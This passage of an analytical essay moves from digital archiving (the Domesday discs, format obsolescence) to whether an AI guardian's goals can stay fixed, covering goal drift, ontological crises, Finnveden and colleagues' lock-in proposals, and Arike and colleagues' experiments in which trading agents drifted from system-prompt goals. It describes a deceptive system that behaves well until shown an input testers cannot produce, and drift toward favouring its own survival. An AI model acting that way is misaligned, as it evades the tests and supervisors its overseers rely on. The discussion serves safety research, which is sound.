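The two teams working on the discs disagreed about what to save. The CAMiLEON researchers wanted to reproduce the original experience, including the slight faults in the pictures. The National Archives wanted the best possible images, even if they looked better than anything a user saw in 1986. The rescuers compare this to the argument over whether to play Bach on a piano. Both teams could defend their choice, because the bits do not determine which features of a record matter.

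The standard also describes a third remedy, which is to leave the file alone and add new explanations. The table compares the three.

| Remedy | What stays the same | What the archive must renew | Error that a checksum cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion | nothing, unless the archive also keeps the original | the file itself | the conversion altered or dropped some content |
| Emulation | the file and its original software | the emulator | the emulator runs the old software wrongly |
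| Added explanations | the file | the explanations | a new explanation gives the file a different meaning |

### How often do formats really die?

David Rosenthal (2009) argued in a talk that Rothenberg's article had exaggerated the danger from obsolete formats. He gave the example of the Unix file system, which organises files on a disk. In 30 years the disks had become a million times larger and the code four times larger, but the system could still read every disk it had ever written. He argued that for widely used software, the disadvantages of an incompatible change outweigh the benefits, because users complain and programmers find it easier to maintain one format than several.

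Later experience supports Rosenthal's view of common formats. Rothenberg expected relational databases, which store data in linked tables, to give way to a newer type. More than 25 years later, they are still the most common kind. JPEG dates from the early 1990s, and practically every computer can still open JPEG files.

The Domesday discs, by contrast, had few owners, so no company had a reason to keep making players or to write software that could read them. Rothenberg had noticed the same thing inside organisations, which convert the documents they use every day but seldom pay to convert those they no longer need. The number of users seems to predict survival better than the age of the format.

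Even lost formats may be recoverable. *Digital Archaeology*, a report on rescuing damaged and neglected data, concludes that with enough resources people can recover much material that most of us would give up as lost. One method uses a magnetic force microscope to read the tracks on a disk directly, but this recovers only the bits, and the rescuer still has to work out what they mean, as Pearce did.

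Thirty years of compatibility is also a short record for a guardian. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer with no other evidence would give a format with that record about a one in 33,000 chance of lasting another million years. A guardian's designers could improve the odds by writing its instructions in plain text, which nearly all software can read. They could not do this for a stored mind, because it would need its own specialised program to run, and possibly only one institution would use that program.

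Archivists have moved towards testing whether people can still use what archives keep. ISO's *Space Data System Practices* (2025), the edition now in force, introduces "preservation objectives", which are specific things that a member of the community an archive serves should be able to do with its information. The archive can check this by asking someone to do them. The edition also adds a "preservation watch", which monitors changes in technology and in the community, and describes techniques other than migration in more detail.

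### Stored goals

If the meaning of a file in an ordinary archive is lost, nobody can use the file. But a guardian might keep using its instructions after their meaning had changed, without triggering any alarm.

Suppose the instructions order an evacuation when a radiation sensor reads more than 10, and the sensors report in rem. Later, technicians replace them with sensors that report in sieverts, a unit 100 times larger. The instructions still match their checksum, but the guardian now orders an evacuation only above 100 times the intended dose. The instructions lack one piece of representation information, the unit, which an engineer might have thought too obvious to record.

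The world can also change so that it is no longer clear how the words apply. An order to protect every person seems clear as long as all people have human bodies. If some people later exist as whole-brain emulations, the guardian must decide whether the order covers them and whether it forbids switching one off. The people who wrote the order may never have considered these questions, and then even a perfect record of what they meant would not answer them.

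Adding explanations is the natural remedy, but it creates a danger that a library does not face. CCSDS points out that when an archive updates the explanation of a file, it changes the information it is preserving even though the file's bits stay the same. Anyone who could edit the definition of "weapon" or "person" in a guardian's glossary could therefore change what the guardian did without altering the instructions that everybody was checking. Freezing the glossary would prevent this, but the glossary would then slowly become as hard to understand as the instructions.

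Borrowing the archivists' tests might be a better safeguard. The founders could record their decisions on many difficult cases, and auditors could regularly check whether the current interpreters reached the same decisions without seeing the recorded ones. If the interpreters agreed with the founders on all of 1,000 cases drawn at random, the auditors could be 95 per cent confident that the interpreters would disagree on fewer than about 3 in 1,000 cases of the same kind. This test could catch the change of sensors if one of the cases included an actual sensor, but it would provide little evidence about cases the founders could not imagine. It would also depend on the same language it checks, because the interpreters would have to understand the recorded cases.

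Storing minds, as Finnveden and colleagues propose, is a stronger answer. A mind that understood the instructions when they were written brings its knowledge with it, so the archive can compute a checksum over a reader of the instructions. But people or machines still have to run that mind correctly, describe the present situation to it and act on its reply. Someone who wanted its approval for a new technology could describe the technology misleadingly without changing any stored bits. The mind could guard against this by studying the new world itself, but by the time it had learned enough to judge, it would no longer match the file that the checksum protects.

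## Can an AI's goals be kept fixed the way a file is?

The trouble with a stored mind that has to learn is one case of a general problem. Error correction guarantees that a machine stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but Finnveden and colleagues concede that it "does not protect against unpredictable changes that arise from correct processing of data". A guardian AI has to learn new facts and adjust its habits to do its job, and any of those changes might also alter its goals. Such an alteration is called goal drift when it goes against the designers' intentions.

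Human goals shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. Designers could presumably build a guardian AI that doesn't get hungry or age, but to be useful it would have to encounter new arguments and unfamiliar facts.

### Where a neural network keeps its goals

It would be simple to argue that an AI's goals can stay fixed if they were stored in a separate file, for example as a formula that scores every possible outcome. The owner could keep many copies of the file and check them every day while the rest of the system learned freely. Finnveden and colleagues think such a design may be possible. But human values seem to be spread over many habits and intuitions, and the researchers say that if AGI's values are too, it will be hard to be confident that new experiences never shift them.

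Present neural networks don't store their goals in a separate file. Training adjusts billions of weights together, and the same weights contribute to many different behaviours. Researchers can influence some behaviours by altering a model's internal activity, but nobody can yet show that a particular set of weights contains the model's goals and nothing else.

A language model's behaviour can change while people use it, even though companies usually leave its weights unchanged during that time. Its output also depends on the context, which is all the text the model takes as input, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its own actions. An agent that had worked for a year would make each decision in a context that nobody had tested.

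A model can give different answers even with the same weights and the same context. An operator can turn off random word choice, but computers round numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. With 16 digits, (10²⁰ + 1) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 comes out as 1. Servers divide the sums among many processors and handle several requests together, so the order can change from one run to the next. The differences are tiny, but when two words are almost tied, they can change which one the model picks and therefore the rest of the answer. Engineers can force a fixed order, which slows the model somewhat, and a vote among several runs handles this kind of random variation well, but neither helps when the context keeps changing.

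### Measuring drift

An operator normally gives a language model its goal in the system prompt, a text the model reads before everything else, so in this case at least the goal is a file. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents keep to that goal in *Technical Report*.

The researchers made the model a portfolio manager at an invented firm and gave it a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. In each simulated quarter the model received new prices and used tools to buy and sell shares. In some runs it also received emails from stakeholders who wanted higher profits, or news of rival funds doing well. None of these messages contained an instruction to change its goal.

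The drift score measures how much interference reduced the proportion of the budget spent on shares that served the goal. A fall from 80 to 60 per cent gives a score of 0.2, and the highest possible score is 1. Arike and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, running each setup 20 times.

When the prompt simply stated the goal, all four models drifted under pressure. Over 30 quarters, the scores were between 0.25 and 0.37 when the goal was low emissions, and between 0.51 and 0.93 when it was profit. Adding a few sentences to the prompt telling the model that this was its only goal nearly eliminated the drift. The emails worked best when they appealed to the model's training to be helpful, for instance by arguing that higher profits would help pension funds.

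In a harder test, the model was told to pursue profit for a while, as a step towards its low-emission goal, and then to switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of seeking profit, even with the emphatic prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back after as many as 64 quarters, or over 90,000 tokens. Its purchases showed no drift in any of 240 runs, though in the hardest conditions it kept a few shares it should have sold. The other models also drifted more by failing to sell than by buying the wrong shares.

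To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the trading history with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the model's own replies with random strings. Drift grew with the number of replies, which suggests that the models were imitating their own past behaviour, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's purchases also drifted when it continued a history that GPT-4o mini had produced, but never when it continued its own.

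The experiment tested models from 2024 in a single artificial setting. The best model's purchases did not drift in any of its 240 runs, so drift is not inevitable over this length of work, but that result only establishes, with 95 per cent confidence, that they drift in fewer than about 1.2 per cent of such runs. The experiment also covers only drift caused by context, which disappears when the operator clears the context. A guardian that learned by changing its weights could drift in ways that clearing the context would not undo. Still, the goal's text stayed the same in every run, so a checksum of it would have matched at every step, even while models bought the wrong shares.

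### When the terms of a goal stop fitting the world

Even a goal stored in a separate file would depend on the rest of the mind, because most goals refer to concepts the system uses to describe the world. Finnveden and colleagues consider this dependence an especially difficult source of drift and relate it to what Peter de Blanc called an ontological crisis in 2011. An ontology is a system's model of what the world contains, and the crisis occurs when the system adopts a better model in which the terms of its goal no longer have a definite meaning.

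Suppose that, before the ventilator was invented, designers told a machine to keep as many people alive as possible. The machine's model marks each person "alive" or "dead" based on pulse, breathing and responses, which always stop within minutes of each other. Doctors then learn to keep a heart beating after the brain has permanently stopped, and to stop a heart for hours during surgery while a pump supplies the brain with blood. The machine learns medicine too, and its new model records the heart and the brain separately.

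| Heart | Brain | Old model | New model, if life means a heartbeat | New model, if life means a brain that can work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating | Can work | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| Stopped | Permanently stopped | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Beating, on a ventilator | Permanently stopped | No such case | Alive | Dead |
| Stopped for surgery | Can work | No such case | Dead | Alive |

Both definitions agree with the old model in every case it covered, so the stored goal gives no reason to prefer either. If a hospital's only ventilator is being used by a patient whose brain has permanently stopped, and another patient would recover with it, a machine that goes by the brain should move the ventilator at once, while a machine that goes by the heartbeat has no reason to, because one heart stops either way.

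With two unsettled cases, each of which could count as alive or dead, there are 2² = 4 ways to translate the goal into the new model. With 20 cases, there are over a million. If a guardian's replicas each improve their models separately, they may choose different translations and start to disagree. If they all adopt the same improvement, they will all choose the same translation, and their agreement will be no evidence that the founders would have chosen it.

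### Waking the original judges

*AGI and Lock-in* proposes leaving unclear cases to stored minds. When one comes up, the institution starts a fresh copy of the original judge, explains the case and asks for a decision. Since it was stored, the copy has had no experiences that could have changed its values. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that treating human minds this way would raise severe ethical problems, and that AI systems might also have interests that matter morally.

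The briefing is the weak point. A judge from before the ventilator was invented must learn some medicine before it can rule, and the selection and order of the facts may determine how it rules. The institution could therefore run many copies, brief each one differently, let them discuss the case and ask them how other copies should be briefed. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to remove much, but not necessarily all, of the arbitrariness.

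Voting would hide any remaining sensitivity to how the judge is briefed. Suppose a judge allows a new technology after 60 per cent of the possible briefings and bans it after the other 40 per cent. A majority of 101 judges with randomly chosen briefings will allow it about 98 per cent of the time. The majority's answer is more repeatable than a single judge's, but no better justified. The institution would learn more from the 60–40 split, which Finnveden and colleagues treat as a reason to suspect drift.

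They also suggest giving a less-informed copy a short, accurate summary of what a better-informed copy wants, to see whether it objects that a rule has been broken. A judge from before the ventilator, told only that hospitals now remove organs from patients whose hearts are beating, would probably be certain that the hospitals had abandoned the rule against killing. A longer explanation might change the judge's mind, but the check was meant to keep long explanations away from the less-informed copy. The check works best on crude drift, such as a system that has started to favour its own survival, and worst where the world has changed most.

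### Resets

For everyday work, the institution could frequently reset its systems to a thoroughly tested state. Arike and colleagues' results suggest this could help, because the drift they measured seems to come mostly from the record of the model's own behaviour. A reset erases that record, but it also erases whatever the system has learned about its job.

The table assumes that a system needs 30 days after each reset to learn its job, and that on any day it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of drifting for a random reason.

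| Days between resets | Share of time the system knows its job | Share of time its goals have drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 60 | 50% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 90% | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 99% | 14% |
| 36,500 (a century) | 99.9% | 73% |

A system that takes 30 days to learn its job would never know it if it were reset every 30 days or sooner. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a way to ease this trade-off. For each skill, the institution would look for the smallest change to a trusted system that adds the skill, test the changed system, and use it as the new reset point. The system would not have to relearn its job after each reset, but every reset would also restore any drift that the tests missed.

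Resets work only against drift that is random or builds up with experience. If a particular argument changes a system's goals, a fresh copy given the same argument will change in the same way, just as the faults that Gray called Bohrbugs return on every retry. A guardian's opponents would have a strong incentive to look for such an argument.

### Supervisors and tests

Some work, such as research, takes long experience. Finnveden and colleagues propose that experienced systems do this work while copies that spend much less time on the subject supervise them and must approve every new design. The supervisors only need to prevent catastrophes, so they can be wrong about many details. But some dangers can be recognized only by an expert, and a supervisor that studies long enough to recognize them is exposed to whatever may have changed the experienced system's goals. Copies of one original also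 share its blind spots, and something has to check the supervisors too.

With tools that show what a network is computing, a supervisor might be able to monitor the part that represents goals and notice a change without learning what argument caused it. This would require identifying such a part, which no one can do yet. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely than not that an institution willing to make large sacrifices could eventually build AGI that is transparent enough for this.

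The institution can also test a system by simulating situations it might face, including crises where it could do serious harm. If the testers are at least as capable as the system, they can find and remove clues that would reveal the test. Asking the system what its goal is may also work, if it is not hiding anything. Arike and colleagues asked their models this at the end of one set of runs, and the models that had drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal.

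A deceptive system could wait to misbehave until it sees an input that no tester can produce. For example, RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. A system could behave perfectly until someone shows it the two primes, and it can check them with one multiplication. Testers cannot show it the primes, so no test will trigger the bad behaviour. They also cannot easily simulate an input that takes decades to unfold. Finnveden and colleagues would supervise the system whenever it meets such an unprecedented input, which assumes that the supervisor can act before the system does.

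### Refusing to learn

An institution that still feared drift could stop its systems from considering dangerous questions. It could settle a troublesome dilemma by choosing an option that was clearly not catastrophic, even if it was not the best. Finnveden and colleagues add that weak AI systems could learn to recognise the argument that caused the trouble and keep it away from the other systems. The institution could also halt philosophy, and then all technological progress, so that no new cases arose. This option is part of the reason Finnveden and colleagues are confident about stability over millions of years on Earth.

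A ban on learning suits a guardian badly. It has to understand a dangerous technology to ban it, so if it isn't allowed to learn, it has to stop everyone else from learning too. That takes far more control over people's lives than banning a few weapons. Diseases would also go on evolving, and a guardian that protects people has to study them. If learning stopped before the guardian could leave the Earth, it would eventually end with the planet.

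### A goal that was wrong when it was copied

All of these remedies compare a system with its original state, so if the original goal was mistaken, they preserve the mistake. A reset erases any improvement, and a less-informed copy will probably take a correction for drift and reject it.

A mistake in the goal could be undetectable when the copies are made. Suppose that, before the ventilator was invented, designers had accidentally trained a machine to keep hearts beating instead of keeping people alive. It would have passed every test, because there were no patients yet whose hearts kept beating long after their brains had died.

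Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a guardian's goal is wrong at the start. If it preserves its goals perfectly for a million years, the expected time under a wrong goal is 50,000 years, because in one case out of twenty the mistake lasts the whole million. Compare an institution whose goals can change. Each year it has a 1 per cent chance of correcting a wrong goal and a 0.01 per cent chance of spoiling a right one. In the long run its goal is wrong for a fraction

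0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.01), or about 1 per cent, of the time.

That is about 10,000 years out of a million, in spells that last a century on average. Freezing the first goal is better only if its chance of being wrong is lower than this long-run fraction. If the institution spoiled good goals as often as it corrected bad ones, it would be wrong half the time, and freezing a goal that was 95 per cent likely to be right would be much better. The comparison also leaves out irreversible harm, and a guardian with a bad goal could do a great deal of it in a century.

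Finnveden and colleagues warn that their methods suppress changes that come from reflection as well as changes that nobody wants. They think it could be good for an institution to resist every source of change except a few that it endorses, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. This would allow corrections, but the guardian would have to tell an honest vote from a manipulated one, and its idea of an honest vote, like any other part of its goal, could drift or be wrong from the start.

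### Karnofsky and Hanson

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the economist Robin Hanson have disagreed about whether digital technology would make lasting stability plausible. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky (2021) imagined a community of simulated people in a virtual environment. Whoever controlled it could program it to reset to an earlier state whenever a chosen feature changed, such as who was in power or which religion was dominant. He found the idea disturbing because it could make a dictatorship last, though it could also protect human rights.

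Hanson criticised this on his blog. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, Karnofsky took Hanson's main point to be that societies would keep competing with each other. Karnofsky admitted that his first account had been "pretty hand-wavy". He argued that technology could remove most of what has ended past regimes, including ageing, generational turnover, limited control over the population and natural disruptions. He agreed that competition was harder to remove, but suggested that it might stop anyway. The first society to develop advanced AI might gain the equivalent of several centuries' lead within months, the major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy, or settlements in space might be easier to defend than to attack.

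Competition affects how far an agent can pursue its goals, as well as whether it survives. Hanson points out in *Long Views Are Competitive* that agents who are poor, or who live in a harsh universe, have to attend more to constraints than to what they want. A guardian that could barely hold off its rivals would have little room to act on its stored goal, even if the goal were perfectly preserved.

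*MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), a review of William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, argues against the idea that immortality brings stable values. Hanson wrote that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, but their values often change greatly, and that software is immortal too, but it "consistently rots". He also doubted that AGI would keep its values in a separate module, and he thought central powers strong enough to limit competition were dangerous in themselves.

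A well-kept program stops working mainly when the systems around it change, as archivists find, or when programmers alter it, so the software example supports Hanson less than it seems to. Karnofsky's virtual environment would avoid such changes, because its controller could keep the surroundings fixed along with the people. A guardian acts in the physical world, which nobody can reset, so Hanson's comparison is fair for a guardian. Karnofsky's reset also needs a program that can detect when the dominant religion has changed, and the meaning of "religion" may shift as the meaning of "alive" did.

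Karnofsky relies on informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel for the details of error correction. In *Value lock-in notes* (2021), Riedel concludes that an AGI could make its goals permanent if stable, goal-oriented AGI exists. Hanson questions that condition.

Finnveden and colleagues partly answer Hanson. An institution that already dominates the world does not need its AI systems to outperform rival systems, because it can forbid them. Human-level systems would be enough, and their designers could use slow and expensive methods to understand and test them. The systems' values would not have to match the founders' in every detail either. For example, a system enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction would be good enough if it stopped all flagrant violations and seldom interfered with ordinary life.

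This makes the problem much easier once the institution is dominant, but it doesn't explain how a slow, careful institution comes to dominate faster rivals. Finnveden and colleagues limit their claim to what would be feasible if most of the world's powers agreed to set up such an institution. They also warn that if people deploy AGI widely before they know how to align it, there may be no time to learn how afterwards. An institution that bans better AI also has to keep finding and stopping everyone who tries to build it, for as long as the guardian lasts.

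Finnveden and colleagues know of no credible objection to total stability, but they admit they lack "arguments that knowably identify and exclude all possible sources of drift". Suppose an owner thinks the remedies have a 60 per cent chance of working, and that a guardian with stable goals has a 99.9999 per cent chance of lasting. If the guardian fails whenever the remedies don't work, its overall chance of lasting is about 60 per cent, and adding replicas can raise only the 99.9999 per cent figure.
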